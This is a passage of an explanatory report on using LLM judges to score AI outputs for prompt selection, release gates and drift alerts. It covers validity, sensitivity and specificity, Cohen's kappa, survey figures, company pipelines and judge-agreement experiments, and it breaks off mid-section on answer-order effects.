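# LLM judges as measuring instruments for release gates and drift alerts

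## What an LLM judge is and which decisions rest on its scores

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) that scores, labels or compares the outputs of another AI system according to written instructions. Companies that sell products built on language models use judges as a cheap substitute for human reviewers. The judge grades a few hundred test answers before a new version goes out, or a sample of the answers customers get afterwards. The company uses the totals to decide which prompt to keep, whether to hold back a release, and when to alert an engineer. The practice dates from 2023. Whether the practice works depends on how closely the judge's scores track what the company cares about.

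### One answer, one verdict

Suppose an online shop sells headphones and runs a support assistant. A customer has opened a pair, dislikes the sound, and asks whether she can still return them. The assistant searches the shop's help pages and finds the returns policy. Customers can return unopened goods within 30 days for a full refund, and opened audio equipment within 14 days for a refund minus a 15% restocking fee. The assistant replies that she has 30 days and will get a full refund.

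The shop's engineers set up a second model as the judge. It receives the customer's question, the policy page, the assistant's reply and a rubric, which is the written criteria it should apply. Under this rubric, a reply passes only if the policy supports every claim in it and it tells the customer what to do next. The judge returns a verdict of "fail" and a rationale, which is that the 30-day full refund covers unopened goods and this customer opened the box.

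Commercial tools produce much the same record. Microsoft's documentation page *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* covers software for testing systems that look up documents before answering. It describes a judge of "groundedness", or how well a response sticks to its sources. The judge gives a score from 1 to 5 and a written reason, and the software marks the response as a pass if the score reaches a threshold, which is 3 by default. Raising the threshold to 4 can lower the pass rate even if the answers stay the same.

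The verdict applies to the whole system under test: the model, its prompt (the standing instructions the engineers wrote), the document search and any other tools. If the search had wrongly fetched last year's returns policy, the assistant could have quoted it faithfully, and the judge, reading the same page, would have passed a wrong answer.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommends using deterministic checks wherever they are sufficient. In its refund example, ordinary code checks that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through and stayed under $100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge assesses what code cannot easily check, such as whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

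### Forms of judging

The headphone verdict is an example of single-output scoring, in which the judge sees one reply and returns a score or label. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two more forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies to the same question, perhaps one from the old prompt and one from the new, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, the judge also sees a reference answer, which a support manager at the shop might have written in advance. A reference answer can be added to either of the other forms.

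In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows quadratically, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Four prompt versions make six pairs per question, and twelve make 66. Single scores avoid this, but they may miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when somebody replaces the judge model. Eugene Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends single scores for fairly objective questions, such as faithfulness to a source, and pairwise comparison for tone or persuasiveness. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* also recommends pairwise comparison, along with classification and scoring against specific criteria, on the grounds that language models are better at telling options apart.

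References take time for people to write, but they help a judge catch omissions that it could miss with the other inputs alone. Suppose a second reply tells the headphone customer, "Yes, within 14 days. Start the return from your orders page." The policy supports every claim in this reply, so a groundedness judge should pass it, even though it leaves out the 15% fee. Microsoft offers a separate "response completeness" judge for such omissions, which needs a correct answer to compare with the reply.

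### Why teams turned to judges

Before 2023, the usual automatic scores for generated text were word-overlap metrics. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a human-written reference. For a support assistant, these metrics can score a correct answer low and a false one high. "You have 14 days" and "send them back within two weeks" mean the same thing but share almost no words. Changing "14 days" to "30 days" makes the answer false, but nearly all the words still match. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, also object that somebody has to write new references for every task.

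Human reviewers don't have this trouble with paraphrase, but they are slow and expensive. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives rough operating ranges from the literature: human review of a thousand outputs costs $1,000 or more and takes several days, while an LLM judge costs $10 to $50 and takes a few hours. Even with rough figures, a gap that large explains most of the appeal of LLM judges for a team that edits its prompt twice a week.

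Two papers from 2023 shaped the practice. Zheng and colleagues named it "LLM-as-a-judge" and tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Liu and colleagues introduced G-Eval, a rubric-style method that gives the model a task description and a criterion such as coherence, has it write its own evaluation steps, and then asks for a score from 1 to 5. Models tended to repeat the same whole number, which produced many ties, so G-Eval multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the results. If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to a 2, 0.5 to a 3 and 0.4 to a 4, the final score is 3.3.

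Both papers tested whether a model could reproduce human ratings on research benchmarks. A shop making a release decision has a narrower question about its own policies and customers, and agreement with human ratings on MT-Bench does not answer it.

### Three decisions

The first decision is which prompt to use. Suppose engineers rewrite the assistant's instructions to make it warmer. They run the old and new versions on the same regression suite, a fixed set of test inputs that they rerun after each change to see whether anything got worse. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run every time. With single scores, the engineers compare the difference between the two pass rates with zero. With pairwise verdicts, they compare the new version's share of the wins, excluding ties, with one half.

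In Commey's example of how such a change can go wrong, a prompt that stresses helpfulness leads the model to answer confidently when its sources are too thin. If the judge misses this, the worse prompt ships and becomes the baseline for the next comparison. If the judge instead scores a better prompt too low, the team discards a real improvement and probably never finds out. Either mistake is usually easy to reverse, but a team that makes this choice every few days will make many of them.

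A release gate blocks a change from shipping when a score misses a threshold. The score is typically the pass rate on the regression suite, and the threshold is either a figure fixed in advance or the score of the version now in service. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a summarising tool should reach a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.40 and a G-Eval coherence score of at least 80% on 1,000 held-out transcripts. Anthropic recommends a pass rate close to 100% for suites that cover tasks an agent already does well, so that any drop signals a fault.

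In higher-stakes work, the judge is one step among several. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a release gate for systems that help investigators of fraud and money laundering. Investigators first decide the right answers. The candidate then goes through fixed checks on format and policy, followed by reference-based metrics, and then several judges score it against a rubric. The team promotes the change or rolls it back, and keeps monitoring it after deployment. The judges are not used on live cases, and people still do the final compliance review.

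If the gate wrongly lets a release through, every customer who asks about refunds is given the 30-day promise, and the shop must then honour it or argue. Wrongly blocking a release delays good work, which is often less harmful, but the blocked change may be the repair for a fault that is affecting customers now.

The third decision comes after release. A drift alert goes off when scores on live traffic move away from a baseline. The shop might have the judge score a sample of each week's replies, and call in an engineer if the pass rate drops well below its usual 78%. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) advises teams to put a confidence interval around the live figure and investigate when its lower end crosses the threshold. This rule is cautious, and on small samples it can trigger needless investigations. With 100 replies and a pass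 rate of 78%, a 95% interval reaches down to about 70%, so a threshold of 72% would trigger an investigation in an ordinary week.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the consequences of misreading an alarm. A team may roll back a healthy product, or it may dismiss the alarm as a quirk of the judge and leave a real fault in service. The cause of an alarm can be unclear because the judge is usually a model that another company hosts and can update without notice. Customers' questions can change too. For example, the shop probably gets more and harder questions about returns in January.

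Live traffic also limits the form of judging. Each question has only one reply, so the judge can't compare replies, and there is usually no reference answer. Drift alerts, the decision most exposed to a change in the judge, therefore have to rely on single-output scoring, which Zheng and colleagues expected to be the least stable form when the judge changes.

### What the score is supposed to measure

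All three decisions treat the judge's total as a measurement. In the social sciences, the quality that someone means to measure is called the construct. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) follows an account from political science that moves from a broad concept to a precise definition of it, then to the indicators that produce scores, and finally to the scores. For the shop, the broad concept is good support. The definition might be a correct and complete answer under current policy, with a clear next step. The rubric and the judge together are the indicator, and 78% is the score.

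Much can be lost when broad qualities are turned into specific criteria. Commey breaks "helpful" and "accurate" into properties that a test can check: the reply gives actionable next steps and avoids jargon, its dates and numbers match the source, and the system declines to answer when the sources are insufficient. The shop's rubric required supported claims and a next step but not completeness, so a reply that leaves out a 15% fee can pass even when the judge applies the rubric correctly.

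A measurement is valid when the scores reflect the construct as defined, and reliable when repeating the procedure gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects these to two kinds of error. Random error, such as a verdict that flips when the judge reads the same reply twice, is a reliability problem. Systematic error is a validity problem, and even a reliable judge can make it, for example by always passing replies with a missing fee.

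*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes a practical test of the distinction. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct alone, and change it when a minimal edit alters the construct. For example, a correct headphone reply should still pass when rewritten in a friendlier tone, but fail if 14 days is changed to 30. Repeating the same call only checks whether the judge is consistent, and agreement with a second judge model doesn't establish validity, because both may make the same mistakes.

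Checking a judge against people requires a calibration set of outputs that both have labelled. For example, the shop's support managers might label 200 replies, and the judge would then score the same 200.

| | Managers pass | Managers fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 144 | 12 | 156 |
| **Judge fails** | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| **Total** | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 144 of 160, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 28 of 40, or 70%. Some tools count a failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two names. The raw pass rate is the share of all outputs that the judge passes, before any correction, here 78%. The true pass rate is the share that the managers would pass, here 80%.

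The two figures are close because the judge's mistakes nearly cancel. It got 28 replies wrong, failing 16 good ones and passing 12 bad ones. The mistakes would not cancel in a week when only half the replies were good. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would report a pass rate of 60%, and the dashboard would show a fall of 18 points when real quality had fallen by 30.

"True" here means true by the managers' standard, which can be unreliable. If one manager fails every reply that omits the fee and another does not, the table above depends on which manager graded the replies, and so do the judge's apparent sensitivity and specificity. Chehbouni and Haddou argue that human ratings of generated text often rest on vague instructions and shifting definitions, so a judge can agree with people without anyone knowing exactly what they agree on. Anthropic recommends writing test cases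 on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

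## What surveys and company accounts say teams do

In the surveys with usable figures, roughly half of the teams that test their AI systems use LLM judges, and somewhat more use human reviewers. The surveys don't show how many teams let a judge's score block a release. Evidence of that practice comes from companies' accounts of their own pipelines and from published advice on building them.

### How many teams use judges

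Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents, systems in which a language model takes several steps and uses tools to finish a task. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses through professional networks, practitioner events and an online course. They kept the 86 responses about systems in production or on trial with a limited group of users. They report that 74% rely on human checks, 52% on LLM judges and 42% on rules written in code.

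Those percentages come from only 31 people, because the question was in an optional second part of the questionnaire. The 52% represents 16 people. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the 95% interval for that figure would run from about 34% to 69%, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading their results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

The wording of the question makes the figure even harder to interpret. It covered methods "currently integrated into your system" that gave respondents confidence in output quality. A judge that screens each reply before the customer sees it would count, as would one that scores a regression suite. The 52% also includes related techniques, such as asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. The share of teams with a judge in a release gate is therefore probably lower, perhaps much lower.

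Two interviewed teams, one that automates insurance claims and one that assists cloud engineers, have a judge rate its confidence in each response. Experts then review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. The teams use these ratings to choose which responses a person reads, not to decide which version ships. Every interviewed team that used a judge paired it with human review, and 12 of the 16 survey respondents did the same.

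Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, by which Pan and colleagues mean a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which show two versions to different users and compare the results. Some may still have rerun a fixed list of questions without expected outputs, but most seem to have lacked the kind of regression suite that a release gate depends on.

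LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has a much larger sample, but LangChain sells evaluation software, and many of the respondents may be its customers. The public survey received 1,340 responses in late November and early December 2025, about half of them from people at companies with fewer than 100 people. Of all respondents, 52.4% ran offline evaluations, on test sets before release, and 37.3% ran online evaluations, on live traffic. The online share rose to 44.8% among those with agents in production.

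LangChain reports that 53.3% of organisations that ran evaluations used LLM judges and 59.8% used human review. Since 29.5% of respondents ran no evaluations, about 38% of all respondents used a judge. LangChain doesn't separate offline from online judge use, so some of that 38% may use judges only on live traffic.

LLM judges were less common among the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed between February and May 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap*. Most of the practitioners build products on other companies' models. Three used LLM judges, for example to check whether a chatbot's answers stuck to the documents it had retrieved. A fourth had considered judges but rejected them as a "black box". Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which someone informally tries the system to see whether its answers seem right, and 17 collected feedback from users.

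Many of these practitioners had evaluation results they couldn't act on, because they couldn't tell from a poor result whether to fix the prompt, the document search or the model. A release gate can likewise block a change without helping anyone repair it.

DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, found even less automation in its 2025–2026 survey. Of its respondents, 17% had automated evaluation of any kind, 38% evaluated by hand, and 31% did not evaluate at all. These surveys probably differ more because of who answered them than because of any change over time. People who attend a summit on agents or fill in a tool vendor's questionnaire are more likely to have built an evaluation system than members of a general data community.

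### Dropbox's pipeline

*A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox tests Dash, a tool that searches a company's documents and answers questions about them. The team first tried word-overlap metrics, but ROUGE scores could be high even when an answer cited no source, and answers with invented file names scored well on another similarity metric. The team then turned to LLM judges, which receive the question, the answer, the source documents where available, and occasionally a reference answer. In one example, the judge gives an answer 4 for factual accuracy but 1 for citation correctness, because it cites a source that was not in the documents.

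The first check runs when an engineer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code. It runs about 150 fixed questions, and automated scorers return the results in under ten minutes. The questions cover cases that matter or often go wrong, such as questions in other languages and ones the documents can't answer. When the engineer tries to merge the change into the main code, the questions run again alongside quick checks on speed and cost, and any missed limit blocks the merge.

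The change then goes to staging, a private copy of the product, where the team uses larger and more varied test sets and stricter thresholds. After a major rebuild, engineers can also run hundreds of requests and compare the results with those from the last accepted version. Once the change is live, judges score a continuous sample of real traffic by the same rules.

Only some of the scores can stop a change:

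| Type of measure | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no check | Citations present; source present | Failure blocks the change |
| Numeric limit | Source F1 of at least 0.85; 95% of responses within 5 seconds | A miss blocks deployment |
| Rubric score | Tone, formatting, narrative quality | Logged on a dashboard |
| Score on live traffic | Accuracy, completeness, faithfulness of citations | Can trigger an alert or a rollback |

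Source F1 combines two shares: how many of the retrieved documents are relevant, and how many of the relevant documents the search retrieved.

Few of the blocking examples need an LLM judge. A timer measures speed, and ordinary code can compute source F1 from a list of the right documents. Code can also detect a missing citation, but deciding whether the cited document supports the claim usually takes an LLM judge or a person. Dropbox logs tone and narrative quality, which code can't score well, but doesn't block on them.

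Dropbox's judges score factual accuracy, which matters most to users, and changes have to meet a baseline of quality. But Kulkarni and colleagues don't list accuracy among either the measures that block a change or those that are logged. They list formatting as logged, yet later say the automated checks catch broken formatting before a merge. Dropbox clearly runs judges inside its release gate, but it is less clear how often a judge's score alone can block a change.

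Dropbox's dashboards for live traffic show rolling medians, for example over one hour, six hours and 24 hours. If Dropbox takes the median over individual answers, it could miss serious faults. The median of a 1-to-5 score stays at 4 or above as long as more than half of the answers score at least 4, so a fault that spoils a third of the answers might not move the median, although it would lower an average or a pass rate.

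Every few weeks, Dropbox staff label a sample of outputs by hand, and they revise the judge's prompt or replace its model if its verdicts have drifted from their labels. For each release, engineers also review 5–10% of the regression suite, which is 8 to 15 answers if the suite is the 150 fixed questions. If the judge were wrong about one answer in ten, engineers who read 8 answers would see no mistakes 43% of the time, and those who read 15 would see none 21% of the time. Engineers can catch a badly broken judge with a review this small, but they can't measure an ordinary error rate.

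### Suites that should nearly always pass

Anthropic's January 2026 guide sorts graders into code, models and people. Code graders are fast and cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they can fail a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Models can grade open-ended answers, but their verdicts vary between runs and need to be calibrated against human experts. Anthropic suggests using a separate model judge for each quality and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

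Anthropic recommends running automated tests on every change as a first line of defence, backed by monitoring, user feedback and human reading of transcripts. It also separates capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite contains tasks the agent struggles with and should start with a low pass rate. Once the agent handles those tasks reliably, they can move into the regression suite, where the target pass rate is nearly 100%.

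hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on the subject, seems to recommend the opposite. They warn that a team passing 100% of its tests probably isn't testing hard enough, and that a 70% pass rate might be more meaningful. The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to different suites. A suite with a 70% pass rate leaves room to measure improvement, while a suite that almost always passes makes a new fault easy to see.

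However, a required pass rate of nearly 100% is practical only if the judge rarely fails good replies. The headphone shop's judge passes 90% of good replies, so it would fail about 15 out of 150 good ones, and a gate set at 98% would block practically every release. The shop could lower the threshold to about 90%, but then a few real failures would be hard to distinguish from the judge's mistakes. Or it could limit the judged part of the suite to cases on which the judge rarely errs.

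The agent's own inconsistency adds to the problem. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Such a task belongs in the capability suite, because it would keep raising false alarms in a regression suite.

The six-stage release gate in *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, published in May 2026, uses LLM judges in its fourth stage, after code checks and reference metrics. Investigators write the rubric that the judges apply. The code checks fail any output that omits a required field, uses a label outside the approved list or cites no evidence, so a fluent report with no evidence can't pass even if a judge would score it highly.

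A judge in this design can abstain. If the judges disagree or report low confidence, an investigator decides the case, and the decision is added to the test data for the next round.

Before using a judge, the team also has to compare candidates' verdicts with investigators' decisions, including on rare types of offence. It checks whether the verdicts stay the same when the answers are reordered, when the wording changes but the length doesn't, and when scanned text contains errors. A new judge must do at least as well as the current one on the highest-risk cases. This is far more checking than Dropbox describes, but it remains a proposal. The paper's main measurements are of how fast the system runs on synthetic data, and none of them tests whether the gate stops bad releases.

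### Code or judges before release

Practitioners disagree about how much to rely on judges before release. In a July 2025 note on hamel.dev, Husain advises teams to prefer assertions and other deterministic checks before release, and to use judges on samples of live traffic. One reason is that pre-release tests run so often that each must be cheap. The other is that test cases can include reference answers, while live questions usually don't have them, so teams depend more on judges after release.

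Judge calls cost little at this scale. At Commey's rough price of $10 to $50 per thousand outputs, judging 150 answers costs $1.50 to $7.50, so a team that does this for twenty changes a day would spend $30 to $150 daily. Making the judge trustworthy is likely to cost more. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 expert labels for each kind of failure the judge must detect. Six kinds of failure would take 600 to 1,200 labels, though an expert can label one output for several failures at once. A check written as a simple rule in code may need only a few passing and failing examples.

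Deterministic checks are also easier to interpret. If a code check passed an output yesterday and fails the same output today, someone has changed the check. A judge can give the same output a different verdict when nobody has changed anything, so an engineer whose change was blocked may reasonably ask for another run. If engineers get used to rerunning the gate until it passes, it soon stops blocking bad changes.

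But code graders also make systematic mistakes. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader consistently marked the correct answer 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991..., and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

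The argument for using judges in release gates is that they can catch failures that code can't detect. Kulkarni and colleagues were surprised by how many regressions came from edits to prompts. Changing one word in an instruction could ruin the accuracy of citations, and people reading the outputs did not reliably catch such faults. These edits are common. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 engineers by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, found that most still adjust a model's behaviour by editing its prompt.

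Commey also sees regression testing as a main use of judges, along with triage, or picking out the outputs that people should read. But Commey wants teams to validate the judge against human labels first, and accepts its scores as evidence of quality only alongside a sample that people have reviewed.

In the headphone shop, code can check that the reply to the returns question contains "14 days" and "15%", but it can't check whether a reply about a damaged parcel promises compensation that the shop doesn't offer, because there are too many ways to word such a promise. A judge in the gate may catch the promise before release, though it will also block some good changes. If the shop doesn't use one, some customers will receive the promise before live monitoring finds it. Whether to use a judge depends on how much harm a day or two of bad answers would do. For a shop that has to honour its promises,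 a judge in the gate is probably worth using, at least for the few failures that cost it money.

Husain doesn't rule this out. His guide with Shankar recommends code for objective rules and judges for failures that need human judgement, and says both can run on the same test set. The practical disagreement is over how many judges a team can keep accurate.

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes a third arrangement. LLM judges discard weak candidate changes early, and A/B tests with real users then show whether the remaining ones achieve their purpose without harming the business. Only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end in a shipped improvement, so screening out weak candidates saves a lot of testing.

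Spotify has good reason not to rely on the judge alone. It rolls back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary measures, such as session length, crash rates and customer retention, and no offline evaluation had flagged those problems. Any judge that only reads outputs would miss much of this harm; even a perfectly accurate judge of playlist descriptions, for example, couldn't detect that the new version makes the app crash.

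A/B tests need many users, though. Anthropic says they take days or weeks to give a clear result, even with enough traffic. A small company could wait much longer, so the regression suite may be its only practical test before release.

### Whether the gates catch regressions

Surveys can show how many teams use judges, and accounts such as Dropbox's can show how a company builds its gate, but none of these sources includes the data needed to tell whether a gate works. A company would have to record, for every change, whether the gate blocked it and whether the change really made the product worse. Kulkarni and colleagues report that Dropbox's gate now catches regressions that used to reach staging, but they don't say how many, or how many good changes it blocked.

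The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 157 companies for *The agent evaluation gap* (2026). In the past year, half had released an agent or AI feature that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer. A quarter had done so more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, yet 34% already let low-risk agents go live without human review, and another 33% were preparing to do so within a year.

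*The agent evaluation gap* describes its sample as self-selected and skewed towards mid-sized companies. The failure figure covers every kind of internal evaluation, so it can't show how often a judge was at fault.

Even a precise figure would not show how good the gates are, because it also depends on how often companies release. If every company released 50 changes a year that passed its tests, and 1.4% of those changes were bad, about half of the companies would have at least one failure that year. If every company released only five, about 13% of the changes would have to be bad to produce the same result.

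Spotify recommends a more direct test, running the judge on A/B test data and checking whether users did better with the version it rated higher. The company gives no results from such comparisons. These comparisons would also leave out changes the judge had already rejected, since those never reach users. To find out how many good changes its judge rejects, a company would also have to A/B test some of the rejected versions.

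## Controlled experiments on how judges score

Few companies record whether the changes their gates blocked were worse, but researchers can build tests for which they know the right verdict. In one kind of test, people and a judge grade the same outputs, and the researchers count how often the verdicts match. In another, the researchers change something unrelated to quality, such as the order of two answers, and check whether the judge's verdict changes. The best recent judges do well on both kinds of test. But results differ so much between judges, and between tasks for the same judge, that a team can't take its own judge's error rate from a published table.

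### Agreement with people

In the original MT-Bench study in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer the benchmark's 80 questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, then compared pairs of answers. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 gave the same verdict as a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, those figures drop to 66% and 63%. Random guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

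Leaving out ties removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including those where GPT-4's verdict depended on which answer came first. The remaining pairs were probably easier to judge. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched ones to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. Two versions of a shop's prompt are usually close in quality, so 70% is a better guide than 85% to how often GPT-4 would have agreed with people on them.

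Raw agreement can also mislead when nearly every output is good. Suppose the headphone shop's assistant improves until the managers pass 95% of its replies, and the engineers test a new judge on 200 of them.

| | Managers pass | Managers fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| **Judge fails** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 190 | 10 | 200 |

The judge and the managers agreed on 180 of the 200 replies (90%), but the judge passed all ten bad replies, and the ten it failed were all good.

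Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters gave verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, each rater passes 95% of replies. By chance they would both pass 90.25% of replies and both fail 0.25%, so p_e is 90.5%. The kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The shop's original judge agreed with the managers on only 86% of replies, but its kappa was 0.58.

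Kappa also changes with the share of good replies. If the original judge kept its 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity while that share rose from 80% to 95%, its kappa would fall to 0.34. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to a team than either summary, and the team also needs them to correct a raw pass rate.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if three labels were used equally. Their raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them.

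By the same arithmetic, the people in the 2023 study, who agreed on 63% of votes with ties included, would have a kappa of about 0.45. The 21 judges may therefore score so alike because the human labels are noisy, and no judge can agree much better with labels that people themselves dispute. JudgeBench, a set of 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct, separates the judges much more clearly:

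| Judge | MT-Bench agreement (ties excluded) | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.44 | 83.1% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |

Llama 3.3 70B would have been a bad choice of judge for a team whose product answers questions of fact, though the team could reasonably have chosen it based on MT-Bench. It agreed with people almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6 on that benchmark, and it is much cheaper.

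Small judges can do even worse on specialised work. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four models small enough to run on a laptop apply yes/no checklists to 49 prompts and responses. The checklists covered legal and technical rules, such as the EU's AI Act and its data protection law. Agreement with the reference labels ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

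### When the human standard moves

These figures all treat the human label as correct, but people revise their verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's explanation for a verdict they had disagreed with, the raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that picks out well-known names from tweets and describes each one. The practitioners graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, then selected the code checks and judge prompts that best matched those grades.

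Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, and later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One of these two gave some outputs bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

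Criteria drift can spoil a calibration set. Suppose the shop's managers pass replies that omit the restocking fee for the first hundred labels, then notice how often this happens and start failing them. No judge with a fixed rubric can match both the earlier and later labels, and its apparent error rate depends partly on when the managers changed their minds. The managers would have to regrade the first hundred replies by the new standard.

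Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because their participants adapted the criteria to the outputs they saw. The evidence is thin, since each person had at most 40 minutes and nearly all worked on the same task. But if Shankar and colleagues are right, release gates have a problem, because a new model may produce a kind of answer that the rubric's writers had never seen, and the old labels can't show how the judge or the managers would grade it.

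A second difficulty is that one person may find two verdicts on the same output defensible. Suppose a reply promises a refund "minus a restocking fee" but doesn't give the percentage. A manager judging whether it is complete could reasonably pass or fail it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that such items are common and that a form with only "pass" and "fail" hides them. If 20 of the shop's 200 replies are like this, and the managers tend to pass them while the judge tends to fail them, agreement drops by up to ten percentage points, even though both might have accepted either verdict if the form had allowed it.

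Guerdan and colleagues asked people and judges to mark every label they considered reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual forced choice of a single label could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. On a task about toxic comments, the best judge by their standard ranked near the bottom under forced choice. Their standard is itself built from these multiple labels, so the result will persuade only readers who accept it.

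Guerdan and colleagues prove, without relying on that standard, that forced-choice labels can't reveal how many people found both options reasonable, however many labels a team collects. The remedy is to add a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both verdicts are defensible. The team can then decide how to treat a "maybe". A release gate might count it as a failure, while a comparison of two prompts might leave it out.

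### Agreement and validity

Some critics would question LLM judges even if the labels were stable and undisputed. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed widely cited papers on LLM judges and found four common assumptions about them, namely that they can stand in for people, evaluate capably, scale, and save money. They argue that researchers adopted judges before testing these assumptions properly, and that validity has to be established in context for each use. Their review is qualitative and not exhaustive, so it shows that the assumptions are widespread but does not measure how often they fail.

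*A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested seven judges in four domains on edits to style and edits to substance. Human annotators determined which way each edit to substance should move the verdict. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.945 for holding steady under edits to style, but only 0.319 for responding to edits to substance.

The judges usually noticed when a claim was widened to cover more cases, but largely missed when a claim became a firmer commitment, as when "we may be able to waive the fee" becomes "we will waive the fee". For a shop that has to honour its promises, this is one of the worst things a judge could miss. A judge that misses these changes can still agree with the managers almost all the time if the calibration set has few replies that contain them.

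The usual reply to the critics is that a judge only has to be good enough for one stated decision, not to measure quality in general. Commey reads the MT-Bench result this way, as support for using judges to screen outputs in some settings, not as proof that they are reliable for every domain, rubric or level of risk.

The shop's judge shows only 60% of any true fall in the pass rate, so a fall of 20 points would look like about 12, which is still enough to stop a disastrous release. A true fall of 2 points would look like 1.2, which the shop couldn't distinguish from noise on a suite of 150 cases.

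This reply is persuasive if the judge makes errors at about the same rate on both versions. But if the new prompt makes the assistant promise things more firmly, and the judge doesn't detect firmness, the judge's specificity will be lower for the new version, and the old calibration set won't show the drop. A team that says its judge is good enough therefore has to test it on the kinds of change the team expects to make, which is close to what Chehbouni and colleagues ask for.

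### Answer order

To test for order effects, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks the same position both times, position decided the verdict. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried this with pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 on only 24%. When the judges were inconsistent, they mostly favoured the answer shown first.

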